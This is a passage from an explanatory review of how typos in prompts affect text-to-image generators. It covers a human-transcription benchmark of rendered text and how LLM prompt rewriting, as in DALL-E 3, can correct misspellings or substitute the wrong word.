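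*Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) provides the clearest recent test of how misspelled prompts affect the words that newer generators draw, including Z-Image-Turbo, FLUX.1-dev and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash. People transcribed the text in each picture, and the researchers measured how far it differed from the text requested. At most difficulty levels, the difference was substantially larger when the prompt contained typos. In 30% of the failures, the models wrote a different misspelling from the one specified.

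So this test expects the generator to copy the typo. A model that corrected the spelling on the sign would lose points, even though a user who had mistyped the word would be pleased with the result. The comparison also doesn't show whether a typo elsewhere in the prompt removes an object or changes its colour. All the pictures used the same seed, and the altered prompts could contain synonyms as well as typos.

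### Rewriting the prompt first

Some systems use a language model to rewrite the prompt before generating the picture. DALL-E 3 does this to add detail (*MetaLogic*, 2025). *MetaLogic* compared pictures from logically equivalent prompts, and added detail would have spoiled the comparison, so it followed OpenAI's documentation and began every prompt with a request to use it "AS-IS".

Rewriting could work as an effective spelling corrector. Given "A red bsll on green grass under a blue sky", a language model might write two sentences about a shiny red ball on a lawn, so the typo would never reach the text encoder. The model would probably also drop five nonsense characters at the end of a prompt. Attacks that use only the encoder would become harder because the attacker would also need a copy of the rewriter. If the rewriter worded its output differently each time, the attacker would also find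 it harder to predict the encoder's input.

Like any spelling corrector, a prompt rewriter can replace a typo with the wrong word. If it changed "bsll" to "bull" when the user meant "ball", it might also add horns, hooves and a fence, and the generator would almost certainly not draw a ball. Rewriting can also undo a deliberate spelling, such as an unusual brand name.

*MetaLogic* did not test typos, and nobody appears to have measured how often prompt rewriting repairs them or makes them worse. In the DALL-E 3 results above, CLIPScore rose by 0.19 points after the alterations, as one would expect if a rewriter had cleaned up the prompts, but so small a change could just as well be chance. Unless researchers turn rewriting off, any such test measures the rewriter, the encoder and the generator together, and a request at the start of the prompt may not turn it off reliably.

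Testing the rewriter by itself would take much less computation, because it doesn't require generating images. A researcher could give it a few hundred misspelled prompts and count how often the rewritten prompt mentions the intended object, mentions a different one, or still contains the typo.
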